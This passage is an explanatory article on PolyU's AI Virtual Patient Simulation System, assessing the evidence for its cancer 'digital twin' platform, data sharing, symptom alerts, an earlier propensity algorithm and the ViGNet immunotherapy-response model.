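# PolyU's AI Virtual Patient Simulation System for cancer treatment

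## What PolyU announced, and the medical problem behind it

The AI Virtual Patient Simulation System is software from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) for planning cancer treatment and following patients through it. PolyU announced the system on 13 August 2026. Prof. Lawrence Chan, an associate professor in its Department of Health Technology and Informatics, leads the team. According to PolyU, the system combines a patient's genomic data, medical images and clinical records into a "digital twin", a computer model of one patient that changes as new data arrive. Doctors would use the twin to track the disease and to estimate how well different treatments might work before choosing one. PolyU considers the system best suited to cancer and critical care, where treatments are numerous and expensive and a patient's condition can change in complicated ways.

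PolyU contrasts this with other medical AI tools, which it says often rely on a single CT scan, a genomic report or static clinical data. It is criticizing them both for using too few kinds of data and for using data from only one point in time. The first criticism applies to many tools, but not all. In 2022, *Multimodal integration of radiology, pathology and genomics* combined scans, pathology slides and genomic features from 247 patients to predict response to lung cancer drugs. Updating over time is less settled. Zheng, Lv and Yao (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in non-small cell lung cancer*, still list using data from many time points as a task for future research.

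The announcement covers a platform and a published model, with very different evidence for each. The platform consists of software for hospital staff and a mobile app for patients. The model, the Visual-Global Relation Fusion Network (ViGNet), predicts whether patients with non-small cell lung cancer will respond to immunotherapy. ViGNet has a paper in the journal *Medical Image Analysis* and a performance figure of 82.55%. PolyU cites no study of the platform, and gives neither a number of patients nor a comparison of the twin's predictions with patients' later outcomes. PolyU presents ViGNet as a way to advance the technology in cancer care but does not state that the platform currently runs it. A good result for ViGNet therefore supports only its predictions of immunotherapy response in this one disease, and is not evidence that the platform can track patients or compare treatments.

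Press coverage does not fill the gap. Healthcare in Europe's *AI-powered “virtual patient” to advance personalised cancer treatment*, which appeared four days later, reprints PolyU's text almost word for word. The only useful addition is an image credit that identifies the ViGNet paper by its first authors, Kong, Wu and Cai. PolyU also credits Chan with an earlier algorithm that estimates treatment response and relapse from genetic or other patient data, and names him as the founder of a university start-up, Advantage Data Vision.

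The virtual patient in PolyU's system is supposed to represent a real patient. The term "virtual patient" also refers to unrelated chatbots that train medical students. Medical Xpress' *'AI virtual patients' diagnostic application breaks spatial and geographical barriers* (2023) describes one from the University of Hong Kong. Two doctors there began developing it in 2020 for students whom the pandemic kept out of hospital classes. Teachers design its cases to match a student's skill.

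### Lung cancer and checkpoint inhibitors

Lung cancer kills more people than any other cancer, with about 2.5 million new cases and 1.8 million deaths in 2022. Non-small cell lung cancer (NSCLC) makes up around 85% of cases. *Defining the tumor microenvironment of non‐small cell lung cancer* divides it into adenocarcinoma (about half), squamous cell carcinoma (about a third) and large cell carcinoma. The remaining lung cancers are mostly small cell cancers, which grow faster. Most people with NSCLC are diagnosed at an advanced stage, when a cure is rarely possible. For decades the main treatment at that stage was platinum-based chemotherapy, and five-year survival rarely exceeded 5–10%, according to *Long-Term Survival Heterogeneity Across PD-L1-Defined Subgroups in Pembrolizumab-Treated Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer*.

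Immune checkpoint inhibitors changed this. T cells, the immune cells that can kill cancer cells, carry a receptor called PD-1. When a protein called PD-L1 on another cell attaches to PD-1, the T cell becomes less active. Khalil and Tsao (2025), in *Tumour- and Non-Tumour-Associated Factors*, explain that antibodies against either protein can restore the T cell's ability to attack. Pembrolizumab and nivolumab, two widely used checkpoint inhibitors, block PD-1, while atezolizumab blocks PD-L1. "Immunotherapy" can also mean cancer vaccines or engineered immune cells, but in lung cancer it usually means checkpoint inhibitors.

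The mechanism also suggests why the drugs so often fail. They remove a brake on T cells, which helps only if the tumour contains T cells. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Immunotherapy Efficacy in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "inflamed" tumours, which are full of immune cells and generally respond better, from tumours where immune cells stay at the edge or are scarce everywhere. Mutations also matter. For example, tumours that have lost the gene *STK11* tend to contain fewer T cells.

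*Soluble immune checkpoints in lung cancer*, a July 2026 meta-analysis, estimates that 20–30% of NSCLC patients respond to immunotherapy. *From Tumour to Bloodstream* (Leporati, Callegari and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 70% of patients with advanced disease get no durable benefit. Long-term survival has still improved. *Age-Stratified Long-Term Outcomes of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors* (2026), which uses Dutch population data, found that 17.7% of NSCLC patients on checkpoint inhibitors were alive after five years, although half had died within about a year.

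"Response" in such figures usually has a narrow meaning. *AI-enabled virtual spatial proteomics from histopathology for interpretable biomarker discovery* uses a common definition, in which a responder is a patient whose tumour shrinks substantially or disappears. Everyone else is a non-responder, including patients whose tumour stays the same size. Some non-responders therefore do fairly well. In a group of about 120 patients on pembrolizumab, *Evaluating the Predictive Value of Clinical Factors for Pembrolizumab Efficacy and Safety* (2025) found that 33% responded and roughly half had stable disease. The typical patient in that group went more than 20 months without progression. Other studies count a set time without progression as a response, so two models that both "predict response" may be predicting different things.

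### What a wrong choice costs

A patient whose tumour does not respond to a checkpoint inhibitor still risks side effects, because T cells without their brake can attack healthy organs. *Real-World Long-Term Outcomes of First-Line Pembrolizumab in Advanced PD-L1 ≥ 50% NSCLC* (2026) pooled 12 studies with 17,506 patients in ordinary care and found side effects in 52% and severe ones in 12%.

Time may be the larger loss. In the pembrolizumab group of about 120 patients, 48% had confirmed progression by the end of the study, but only about a quarter of all patients had received any further treatment. So for many people, the first treatment was also the last. It can also be hard to tell whether a drug is failing. Immune cells entering a tumour can make it look bigger on a scan before it shrinks, which oncologists call pseudoprogression. Stopping at that point would take away a drug that works,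 but if the tumour is really growing, waiting would give it more time. In a few patients, the cancer speeds up sharply after treatment starts, a pattern called hyperprogression, whose cause researchers do not yet fully understand.

Each cycle also adds to the cost of treatment. The median patient in the same group received eight cycles, and one patient received 56. *Seeing the Unseen*, a post about another AI predictor, argues that patients whose tumours are completely resistant should not have to bear the drugs' side effects and costs.

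The opposite mistake, withholding a drug that would have helped, doesn't show up in the patient's record. *Five‐year outcomes of pembrolizumab versus chemotherapy in Chinese patients* (2025) gives some idea of how much patients could lose this way. In that trial, estimated five-year survival was nearly twice as high on pembrolizumab as on chemotherapy at every PD-L1 level examined. The gain was largest in patients with high levels, but patients with low levels appeared to gain too, though the analysis of that subgroup was exploratory. A model that reduces useless treatment by recommending the drug to fewer patients could easily harm those who would have benefited.

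### How doctors choose patients today

The usual guide is the amount of PD-L1 on the tumour. A laboratory stains a piece of the tumour for the protein, and a pathologist estimates the percentage of living tumour cells with stain on their surface, called the tumour proportion score. The important thresholds are 1% and 50%. Leporati and colleagues report that about half of advanced tumours reach the first and about a third reach the second. Patients who score 50% or above and don't have certain mutations that call for other drugs commonly receive pembrolizumab alone as their first treatment.

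The logic is sensible, since a drug that blocks the PD-1/PD-L1 signal should work best where the signal is strong. High scorers do respond more often. In a trial that enrolled only patients who scored 50% or above, 44.8% of those given pembrolizumab responded, compared with 27.8% of those given chemotherapy. But more than half of the pembrolizumab group did not respond, even though their scores marked them as the best candidates.

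Part of the problem is that PD-L1 is hard to measure. It varies from one region of a tumour to another and between the original tumour and its metastases, so a small biopsy can miss it. One of the several commercial tests, SP142, tends to give lower scores than the others. Tumour cells can also start making PD-L1 in response to their surroundings, so a score may not hold later. Even a perfect measurement would leave out most of what matters, such as whether T cells have reached the tumour.

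PD-L1's ability to separate responders from non-responders varies widely between studies. The standard measure is the AUC, the probability that a marker ranks a randomly chosen responder above a randomly chosen non-responder, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 2022 study of 247 patients reported an AUC of 0.73 for PD-L1, while *Context-dependent value of HLA class I diversity* (2026) reported 0.51. I would not read much into either number alone, but a marker whose performance varies this much is a weak basis for a decision about an individual patient.

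The other marker with a long research record is tumour mutational burden (TMB), the number of mutations per million letters of the tumour's DNA. Tumours with more mutations make more abnormal proteins, which give T cells more chances to recognise the tumour as foreign. Doctors do not use TMB routinely in NSCLC. The reference method requires sequencing all of the tumour's protein-coding genes, which is expensive, and laboratories disagree on the threshold for a high TMB. The two studies that measured PD-L1 found AUCs of 0.61 and 0.64 for TMB.

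A marker can identify patients who are more likely to respond to a drug and still miss most of those who do respond. *Strategies to Overcome PD-1/PD-L1 Blockade Resistance* (2025) cites a study of pembrolizumab in many kinds of solid tumour, in which 30 of 102 patients with high TMB responded (29%), compared with 43 of 688 without it (6%). Restricting the drug to patients with high TMB would therefore have denied it to 43 of the 73 patients who responded.

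Another difficulty, which adding more markers does not automatically solve, is that some features of a tumour predict a bad outcome on any treatment. Khalil and Tsao report survival in a trial called MYSTIC by whether the tumour had a mutation in the gene *KEAP1*. On the checkpoint inhibitor durvalumab, patients with the mutation lived 7.6 months and those without it 14.6. The chemotherapy group had the same seven-month gap, with survival of 6.3 and 13.3 months, so the durvalumab figures alone are not a reason to avoid the drug. The mutation identified patients with worse disease but was little help in choosing their treatment.

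### The data a model can use

Researchers hope to do better by combining several kinds of data, each of which captures something the others miss.

A whole-slide image is a digital scan of a thin, stained slice of tumour. At a typical resolution of about 0.25 micrometres per pixel, one square centimetre of tissue fills 1.6 billion pixels, so software normally cuts the image into small tiles before analysing it. The image shows the shapes and positions of cells, including whether immune cells have entered the tumour. Hospitals already make such slides to diagnose cancer, so they are a cheap source of data once a scanner is available.

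A gene expression profile shows how active each of many genes is in a tissue sample. Cells copy their active genes into RNA, and a laboratory measures the amount of RNA from each gene. The resulting list of numbers can show, for instance, that genes typical of T cells are highly active. This differs from a report of DNA mutations, which are used to calculate TMB, although PolyU also calls ViGNet's gene expression data "genomic".

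A CT scan builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays. It shows far less detail than a slide but covers the whole tumour and any spread to other organs, and doctors can repeat it without taking tissue. The clinical record adds age, laboratory results, earlier treatments and notes on the patient's general condition. In the pooled data on 17,506 patients, those whose illness substantially limited their daily activities had about twice the risk of death of fitter patients, though the estimate was imprecise.

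The kinds of data also differ in how often they change, which matters for a twin that is supposed to update continuously. Scans, blood tests and symptoms can provide new information every few weeks. Slides and gene expression profiles normally come from a biopsy, an invasive procedure that doctors are reluctant to repeat. PolyU says ViGNet works from slides, gene expression and a text label for the type of cancer, so most of its inputs stay fixed between biopsies.

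## How the platform collects, shares and monitors patient data

Hospital staff enter scans, test results and records into PolyU's system through the clinicians' platform, and patients add records and daily symptoms through a mobile app. A QR code moves information between clinics, hospitals and devices, and the software alerts the care team when a measurement or symptom looks abnormal. PolyU describes each of these functions in a sentence or two, without citing any technical documents.

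The patient app, QR code and alerts first appear in PolyU's August announcement. The system was a finalist for a mobile health technology award at the Mobile World Congress, a trade fair held in Barcelona in March. PolyU (2026) afterwards described a platform that supports medical professionals with "simulated cases and predictive analysis", but did not mention these three functions. In May, a summary of a talk by Chan in Chu Hai College's *Seminar Series on Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Science and Dental Science* (2026) added that the system adapts to changing conditions. The team may have built the app, code and alerts earlier, but PolyU gives no dates and does not say whether any patients have used them.

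### What the hospital supplies

The clinicians' platform takes in genomic data, medical images, pathology reports, laboratory results and clinical records. Showing all of these in one place could be useful even without AI, because treating lung cancer often involves a surgeon, an oncologist, a radiologist and a pathologist, whose information may be stored in separate computer systems. PolyU says the platform simplifies joint consultations and referrals. A hospital could check this fairly easily, for instance by timing referrals before and after installing the software, but PolyU reports no such measurement.

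Combining the data in a model is harder than displaying them. Two hospitals may report the same blood test in different units. For example, a creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) of 1 milligram per decilitre equals about 88 micromoles per litre, so confusing the units would cause an error by a factor of about 88. Data standards exist to prevent such errors. Hospitals commonly store scans in the DICOM format, and many exchange records through FHIR, which gives each item, such as a blood test, a fixed structure with its unit and date. PolyU does not say which standards the platform uses or whether it collects data from hospital systems automatically. If staff must upload the data, the twin will be out of date whenever they are too busy to do so.

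Few patients have had every test, and gene expression profiles are not part of routine lung cancer care. For a patient without a profile, the software could make no prediction, fill the gap with an estimate, or use a model that needs fewer kinds of data. Each option has drawbacks. Making no prediction would exclude many patients, and an estimate could make a prediction look better founded than it is. Which tests are missing can also be informative, because doctors order more tests when they are worried. A model can learn that patients who had a certain test tend to do badly, then make wrong predictions at a hospital that gives everyone the test. PolyU does not say how the platform handles missing data.

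It is also unclear whether the platform takes in whole-slide images. PolyU's list includes pathology reports, which are a pathologist's written conclusions, and "medical imaging", which could mean only scans. A hospital that supplied only the report could not use ViGNet, which needs the slide image.

PolyU says the twin follows a patient's condition "in real time". A patient might come to hospital every three weeks for an infusion and a blood test, and have a CT scan every two or three months. Between visits, the only new information comes from the patient's own entries in the app, so on most days the twin would combine old hospital data with a new symptom diary. That could be valuable, since a lot can go wrong in three weeks, but it is much less than continuous measurement of the tumour.

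PolyU does not say whether "continuously updated" means that only the patient's file is updated or that the model is too. In the first case, new results go into the file and a fixed model calculates a new prediction. In the second, the model keeps learning from new patients, so its prediction for a given patient could change from one month to the next even if nothing about the patient had changed. A test of last year's version would then not fully apply to this year's.

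### What the patient adds and sees

Patients can use the app to upload medical records, log their symptoms each day and track their health. Uploading helps most when a patient moves between institutions that do not share records. But an uploaded record may be a phone photograph of a printed report, and software that reads the text can misread a digit or date an old result as today's. PolyU does not say whether anyone checks an upload before it affects a prediction.

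Patients may also find large files hard to upload. Hong Kong's public system for sharing health records, eHealth, has an app that lets people deposit records themselves. The Standard's *Updated eHealth app feature for authorizing three mainland hospitals* reports that, according to the Health Bureau, citizens often find it hard to upload high-resolution radiology images. The bureau therefore let patients authorise three hospitals in mainland China to deposit the images directly. PolyU's app would probably have the same problem with CT scans, and a greater one with whole-slide images.

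A symptom log is much more useful when patients answer the same questions on the same scale each time, because a note such as "felt worse today" is hard to compare with last week's entry. One standard questionnaire, the US National Cancer Institute's PRO-CTCAE, covers how often a symptom occurred, how bad it was and how much it interfered with daily life. PolyU does not name a questionnaire or list the symptoms that patients can record.

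Patients also skip days. A patient who logs nothing may feel well, may have tired of the app, or may be too ill to use the phone. Software that treated missing entries as an absence of symptoms would make its worst mistakes with the sickest patients. A reminder followed by a phone call would help, but the calls would require staff.

PolyU says more about what doctors see than about what patients see. Doctors get an overview of the patient's condition and predictions for different treatments. Patients can "track" their health, which could mean seeing anything from a chart of their own entries to the twin's predictions. If they can see the predictions, a patient who reads on a phone that a drug has a 20% chance of working might refuse it, even if a doctor would still recommend it because the alternatives are worse.

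### The Deep Feature QR code

According to PolyU, an "encrypted Deep Feature QR code" transfers medical data securely between clinics, hospitals and devices. PolyU does not explain what the code contains and cites no patent or paper on it, but its contents can be partly inferred from its name and the limited capacity of QR codes.

A QR code stores data as a pattern of black and white squares. The largest standard version has 177 squares on each side and holds at most 2,953 bytes. That maximum applies at the lowest level of error correction, the redundant data that keeps a code readable when part of it is dirty or damaged. At the highest level, the capacity falls to 1,273 bytes.

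A medical image is far too big to fit in a QR code. ASTRI's *通過醫學影像分析進行早期癌症篩查的智慧醫生助理* (2025), a factsheet from a Hong Kong technology institute on AI for cancer screening, puts one digitised cervical slide at several gigabytes. Even a one-gigabyte slide would need about 339,000 QR codes.

"Deep features" is a common machine learning term for the output of an encoder, the part of a neural network that turns raw data, such as an image, into a short list of numbers that a model can use. PolyU does not give the length of its lists, but a list of 512 numbers of 4 bytes each, for example, would take up 2,048 bytes and fit into one code. The other obvious way to use so little space is to store the data elsewhere and put a web link and an encryption key in the code.

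| Content | Approximate size in bytes | Fits in one QR code? |
|---|---|---|
| Slide image of one gigabyte | 1,000,000,000 | No |
| Activity of 20,000 genes, 4 bytes each | 80,000 | No |
| 512 features, 4 bytes each | 2,048 | Yes, at the two lower of four error-correction levels |
| Web link and encryption key | 150 | Yes |

Encryption would add only a few dozen bytes, so it does not change these answers. The code therefore probably carries either compressed features or a link and a key, though it could also carry a short text summary, or both features and a link. The name suggests features, but the promise to transfer "medical data" fits a link better, because a doctor could not read features as a medical record.

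A code that contained the features would work without an internet connection, and no central server would need to hold the patient's data for the transfer. But the receiving hospital would need software that could read the same features, and an update to the encoder could make old codes useless. A pathologist would still need the original slide to give a second opinion. Features are not anonymous, and researchers have reconstructed rough versions of the original images from some encoders' features alone, so the encryption would matter. Every clinic reading the codes would need to be able to decrypt them, and if all clinics shared one key, stealing it could expose every patient's code. A patient also could not cancel a code that somebody had already photographed.

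If the code contained a link, the data would stay on a server and the code would give access to them. The receiving hospital could then open full scans and the latest results, and the operator could record who had looked at the data and let the link expire. But the server would hold many patients' data in one place, which would make it a more attractive target. Anyone who photographed the code might also be able to open the record, unless the system required further proof of identity. The eHealth feature for mainland hospitals requires patients to show their Hong Kong identity card with an "Authorisation QR Code", so a copy of the code is not enough.

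There is some evidence that the system uses a server. PolyU (2025) described a "cloud-based platform" from Chan's start-up, Advantage Data Vision, that predicts immunotherapy response. The company's exhibitor entry for the China International Import Expo, CIIE's *Advantage Data Vision Limited*, also calls its platform cloud-based and describes it in much the same words that PolyU used for the system in March. The platform and the system are probably versions of the same product.

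The exhibitor entry also lists insurers, hospitals and clinics among the organisations the platform serves, but does not specify what insurers would see. A patient who records breathlessness for an oncologist would probably not expect an insurer to read it. Encrypting the QR code would not prevent that, because encryption protects data only from people without permission. PolyU also expects the data the system collects to inform drug development and clinical trials, but does not say how patients would agree to this or refuse it.

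### Alerts to the care team

Chan says the system can act as a "monitoring sentinel" that alerts healthcare teams when a patient's biomarkers or symptoms are abnormal. The simplest rule for deciding what counts as abnormal is a fixed limit, such as a temperature above 38°C. The software could also compare patients with their own earlier readings, or raise an alert when a model predicts a problem. PolyU does not say which rules its system uses, who receives the alerts, how quickly that person must respond or what happens at night.

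Checkpoint inhibitors make it hard to choose an alert rule, because their serious side effects can start with ordinary symptoms. A new cough may come from a cold or the cancer, or it may be the first sign of pneumonitis, a sometimes fatal lung inflammation that these drugs can cause. Many people with lung cancer cough anyway, so an alert for every cough would be useless. An alert for a cough that had clearly worsened over three days might be much better, but only a test on real patients could show that.

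PolyU reports no such test. Researchers have run large randomised trials of a simpler arrangement, in which patients report symptoms electronically and staff respond. *Symptom Monitoring With Patient-Reported Outcomes During Routine Cancer Treatment* (Basch and colleagues, 2016) randomly assigned 766 patients on chemotherapy for advanced cancer at one New York hospital to usual care or to regular reporting of 12 common symptoms. Nurses received an email when a symptom became severe or worsened sharply, and oncologists saw a printed summary at each visit. After six months, quality of life had improved in 34% of the patients who reported symptoms and 18% of those in usual care. Fewer patients in the reporting group visited an emergency department (34% against 41%), and they stayed on chemotherapy longer, averaging 8.2 months against 6.3.

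A follow-up in 2017 found a median survival of 31.2 months with symptom reporting and 26.0 months without it. Nurses acted on about three quarters of the alerts, for example by phoning with advice, prescribing a drug for the symptom or arranging a change in chemotherapy. This may have prevented complications and allowed patients to tolerate treatment for longer. However, the trial took place at a single specialist hospital, and its main measure was quality of life rather than survival.

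The trial closest to PolyU's idea involved only lung cancer. *Randomized Trial Comparing a Web-Mediated Follow-up With Routine Surveillance in Lung Cancer Patients* (Denis and colleagues, 2017) tested a system in which patients in France scored their symptoms online every week after their initial treatment. An algorithm emailed the oncologist when the scores suggested a relapse or a complication. Median survival was 19 months in this group and 12 months with routine follow-up. The trial analysed only 121 patients and stopped early because of the good result, and trials that stop early for that reason tend to overestimate the benefit.

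The PRO-TECT trial tested whether symptom reporting would work in ordinary clinics. Basch and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Effect of Electronic Symptom Monitoring on Patient-Reported Outcomes Among Patients With Metastatic Cancer*. They randomly assigned 52 US community cancer practices, with 1,191 patients in total, to use weekly symptom surveys or continue usual care. Patients in the survey group answered online or through an automated phone call, and nurses received alerts about severe or worsening symptoms. Patients completed more than 90% of the surveys. After three months, their physical function averaged about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale than in the usual-care group, a small but real difference.

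The final results of PRO-TECT, published in 2025, showed no significant difference in survival. But patients in the survey group kept their physical function longer and went longer before a first emergency visit. The trial is larger than the earlier ones and closer to everyday practice, so its survival result should count for more. Symptom reporting seems to help patients feel and function better, but a hospital should not expect it to extend their lives.

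None of these trials tested a digital twin, and all depended on staff to read and act on the alerts. PolyU's system could improve on their results if it adds a more accurate rule, but it could do worse if it adds more alerts without more nurses.

False alerts add up quickly. Suppose 1,000 patients each send one reading a day, and the software raises a false alarm on 1% of readings. That makes 10 false alerts a day, which take 100 minutes of nursing time if each takes 10 minutes to check. If two patients have real emergencies on one day and the software catches both, the nurse receives 12 alerts, of which 10 are false, even though the software was right about 99% of the harmless readings.

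Monitoring more symptoms produces more false alerts. If each patient reported 12 symptoms a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 114 of every 1,000 patients would trigger at least one false alert daily. A stricter rule would reduce that number but miss more emergencies. Nurses who see mostly false alerts may also respond more slowly to all alerts. To judge the "sentinel", a hospital would need to know at least how many alerts it raises per patient and what share of them lead to a change in care, but PolyU publishes neither number.

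### An earlier algorithm with the same name

The name "Virtual Patient Simulation System" was in use before PolyU announced its system in August. PolyU (2025) lists a project of that name by Chan among its silver medal winners at the International Exhibition of Inventions in Geneva in April 2025. Inventions Geneva's catalogue entry, *Virtual Patient Simulation System*, describes an algorithm that combines markers "to predict treatment propensity" and simulates outcomes such as response and relapse.

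This appears to be the algorithm that PolyU calls "synergistic markers". PolyU says it presents results as probability estimates and decision curves, which graph whether acting on a model's predictions would do more good than harm. It runs on a powerful workstation or in the cloud. The workstation option could matter for privacy because a hospital could keep patients' data on its own premises.

The published method addresses the bias that arises in medical data because doctors do not choose treatments at random. For example, if doctors give chemotherapy after surgery mainly to younger patients, who live longer anyway, a model trained on these records could wrongly attribute their longer survival to the chemotherapy. A patient's propensity score is the probability of receiving a treatment, given characteristics such as age.

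In *Synergistic markers based on inter-covariate association estimate treatment option with lower propensity* (2023), Chan and Sihoe proposed using how genes vary together to reduce this bias. Their method first rescales each gene's activity so that its average is 0. For every pair of genes, it then measures how strongly their activity is correlated among treated patients and, separately, among untreated patients. It selects the pair whose correlation differs most between the two groups, then adds one gene at a time, always choosing the gene that increases the total difference most.

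It then calculates two numbers for each patient, where *z* is the rescaled activity of a selected gene:

- *s*₁ = (sum of all *z*)² − (sum of all *z*²)
- *s*₂ = (sum of all |*z*|)² − (sum of all *z*²)

The first marker is high when a patient's genes deviate from the average in the same direction. The second depends only on the size of the deviations. For a patient with three genes at 1, 1 and 1, both markers equal 6. If the third gene is at −1 instead, *s*₁ falls to −2 while *s*₂ stays at 6. A support vector machine, a standard machine-learning method, then uses the two markers to estimate whether the patient received the treatment.

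Chan and Sihoe tested this on public data from 186 people who had had surgery to remove early-stage NSCLC. The algorithm had to identify which of them had received further treatment afterwards. It worked with 195 genes in 166 patients and performed best with six of those genes. In the other 20 patients, it reached an AUC of 0.78. With only 20 patients, that figure is very uncertain. Even if half of them had received the treatment, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.57 to 0.99.

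The AUC measures how well the algorithm estimated who had been treated. The study did not test whether the algorithm could predict response, relapse or survival, so PolyU's description of an algorithm that predicts "cancer treatment responses and relapse" goes well beyond what the study tested.

Chan and Sihoe suggest that a model of patients' outcomes could use the estimated treatment in place of the real one. They found that propensity scores differed significantly between patients who did and did not receive the treatment, but not between those whom the algorithm classed as treated and untreated. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the bias has gone. A more serious problem is that the estimate comes entirely from the patient's gene activity, so two patients with the same gene activity get the same estimate even if only one of them received the drug. A model given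 only the estimate could learn which gene patterns go with longer survival, but not what effect the treatment itself had.

PolyU does not say whether the 2026 system contains this algorithm. The shared name and inventor suggest a connection, but PolyU may have kept the name and replaced the method. Its August announcement presents a different model, ViGNet, for cancer care.

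## How ViGNet predicts response to immunotherapy

ViGNet is a neural network trained on data from earlier patients whose responses to immunotherapy were known. It used this data to learn a rule for predicting whether a patient will respond, instead of following a rule written by its developers.

PolyU names three inputs (slide images, gene expression profiles and "cancer-type text") and two components, a "multi-scale visual encoder" and a "gene-driven encoder". A figure from the ViGNet paper, which Healthcare in Europe reprinted, also shows two preparatory steps for the slides, colour normalisation and tissue masking. Neither source gives formulas, the network's size or the training method.

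Many published models combine slides with gene expression, and most of them follow roughly the same steps. One of them, LIRA, described in JNCCN 360's *Multicenter RNA and Pathology Analysis Predicts Immunotherapy Outcomes in NSCLC* (2025), also predicts how patients will do on immunotherapy. Many others predict survival instead, which mainly changes the last step. The table lists the usual steps and what PolyU has said or the figure shows about each one in ViGNet. Where there is no information, comparable models are the best guide, though ViGNet may work differently.

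| Step | What usually goes in and comes out | What is public about ViGNet |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue masking | Whole slide → tissue without background | ViGNet's developers did this |
| Colour normalisation | Tissue in its original colours → tissue in standard colours | ViGNet's developers did this |
| Patching | Tissue → thousands of small squares | Nothing |
| Visual encoder | Each patch → a list of numbers | It is "multi-scale" |
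| Pooling | Thousands of lists → one list for the slide | Nothing |
| Gene encoder | Activity of thousands of genes → a short list | It is "gene-driven" |
| Text encoder | Name of the cancer type → a short list | The text is an input |
| Fusion | Slide, gene and text lists → one combined list | The model's name includes "Relation Fusion" |
| Classifier | Combined list → a score for response | It classifies response |
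| Training loss | Score and real outcome → size of the error | Nothing |

### Preparing the slide

Much of a slide scan can be blank glass. Tissue masking removes it, usually by finding a threshold of colour intensity that separates the pale background from the stained tissue. This saves computing time and stops the network from learning from features unrelated to the tumour, such as the size of the empty margin.

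Variation in colour is a harder problem. Laboratories normally stain tumour slides with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other material pink. The exact shades depend on the dyes, the thickness of the slice and the scanner. If most of the responders in the training data came from a hospital with unusually purple slides, a network could learn to associate purple with response, and would then fail at other hospitals.

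Colour normalisation adjusts every slide to match a reference. One common version, the Reinhard method, does this separately for brightness and for two measures of colour:

new value = (old value − slide average) × (reference spread ÷ slide spread) + reference average

"Spread" here is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the pixels vary. Suppose a slide has an average brightness of 60 and a spread of 10, and the reference has an average of 70 and a spread of 15. A pixel with a brightness of 50 becomes (50 − 60) × 15/10 + 70 = 55, which is still darker than the slide's average.

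The masking should come first, because otherwise the formula would change the tissue's colour by an amount that depended on how much glass was in the picture. For example, if the tissue had an average brightness of 60 but blank glass with a brightness of 95 filled half the image, the slide average would be 77.5.

Normalisation can also remove real information. A tumour with densely packed nuclei really is more purple than one with few, and matching the averages makes the two look more alike. It also doesn't fully hide where a slide came from. In 2021, Howard and colleagues found that networks could still identify the hospital after colour normalisation.

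### From patches to features

Slide models next divide the tissue image into patches. At 0.25 micrometres per pixel, one square centimetre of tissue gives about 24,400 patches of 256 by 256 pixels.

An encoder then turns each patch into a list of numbers, called features. Developers often use an encoder that someone else trained. *Multi‐Omics Integration Identifies a CDH3‐Associated Malignant Epithelial State and Immunosuppressive Niche*, a study of thymus tumours, used ResNet-50, a standard image network. Slide models typically take 1,024 features per patch from this network, which reduces the square centimetre from 4.8 gigabytes of uncompressed pixels to about 100 megabytes of features.

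Developers can also train an encoder on slides without using patients' outcomes. The survival model in *Graph attention-based fusion of pathology images and gene expression* uses contrastive learning. The software makes altered copies of each patch by changing the colours, blurring the image or cropping it. The encoder learns to give similar features to copies of the same patch and different features to different patches. Because the colours of the copies vary at random, the encoder also learns to rely less on exact shades, which helps with the staining problem.

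### Why use several magnifications?

The area of tissue a patch covers determines which features the encoder can detect. At 0.25 micrometres per pixel, a 256-pixel patch is 64 micrometres wide, enough for only a few tumour cells side by side. The encoder can detect the shape of a nucleus or recognise a T cell. At 2 micrometres per pixel, a patch with the same number of pixels is 512 micrometres wide and covers 64 times the area. Individual nuclei become blurry, but the boundary between the tumour and the surrounding tissue may be visible.

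Both views matter for predicting response to immunotherapy. A high-power patch full of T cells could come from the middle of an inflamed tumour, which is a good sign, or from the edge of a tumour that the T cells have failed to enter, which is a bad one. The two patches might look almost identical, so the wider view is needed to distinguish them. But the wider view alone might not show whether the small dark dots are T cells.

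A simple way to combine the two views is to attach the features of each low-power patch to those of all the high-power patches inside it, so that every small patch comes with a description of its neighbourhood. *Graph attention-based fusion of pathology images and gene expression* instead links neighbouring patches in a graph and passes information along the links. *A hypergraph-based model for tumor prognosis using local and global information fusion* (2026), published in the same journal as the ViGNet paper, uses a hypergraph, where a single link can join many patches.

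ViGNet's "multi-scale" encoder probably works at several magnifications, but the term is also commonly used for a network that combines early layers, which detect small patterns such as edges, with later layers, which detect larger ones. Such a network could be limited to one magnification. It would then have trouble distinguishing the middle of a tumour from its edge, because the image patch would not contain the necessary information.

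### Attention pooling

The network now has thousands of lists of features but needs to make one prediction. Attention pooling combines the lists into a weighted average, and the network learns which patches should get more weight. A plain average would weight every patch equally, so a few patches with T cells could have little effect among thousands without any.

Many slide models use a version that Ilse, Tomczak and Welling proposed in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018). It has three steps, where *h* is the list of features for one patch:

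1. Score each patch: score = *w* · tanh(*V* *h*)
2. Turn the scores into weights: weight = exp(score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all patches
3. Average the features: slide features = sum of weight × *h* over all patches

*V* is a table of numbers and *w* is a list of numbers, and the network learns both during training. The tanh function squeezes each value to between −1 and 1. The softmax function then makes all the weights positive and add up to 1.

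Suppose a slide has just three patches, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the encoder gives each patch two features. In this example, the first feature measures immune cells and the second measures dead tissue, though real features rarely have a clear meaning.

| Patch | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Immune cells | Dead tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
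| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Weighted average** | | | | **0.71** | **0.36** |
| **Plain average** | | | | **0.47** | **0.57** |

Patch A has the most influence on the result, so the slide counts as rich in immune cells. A plain average would make it look as if it had slightly more dead tissue than immune cells.

It is harder for one patch to stand out on a real slide than in the example because a real slide has far more patches. If one patch among 24,400 scored 2 and all the others scored 0, its weight would be only about 0.03%. To get half of the total weight, it would need to score about 10 points more than the others. In practice, the weight usually spreads over many similar patches.

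The main attraction of the method is that nobody has to mark the important patches by hand. The developers need to know only whether each patient responded, and the network adjusts *V* and *w* until the weighted averages help to predict the outcome. But a few hundred patients provide only a few hundred labels for perhaps millions of patches, so the network can easily learn to rely on a feature that happened to be common among the responders, such as a fold in the tissue.

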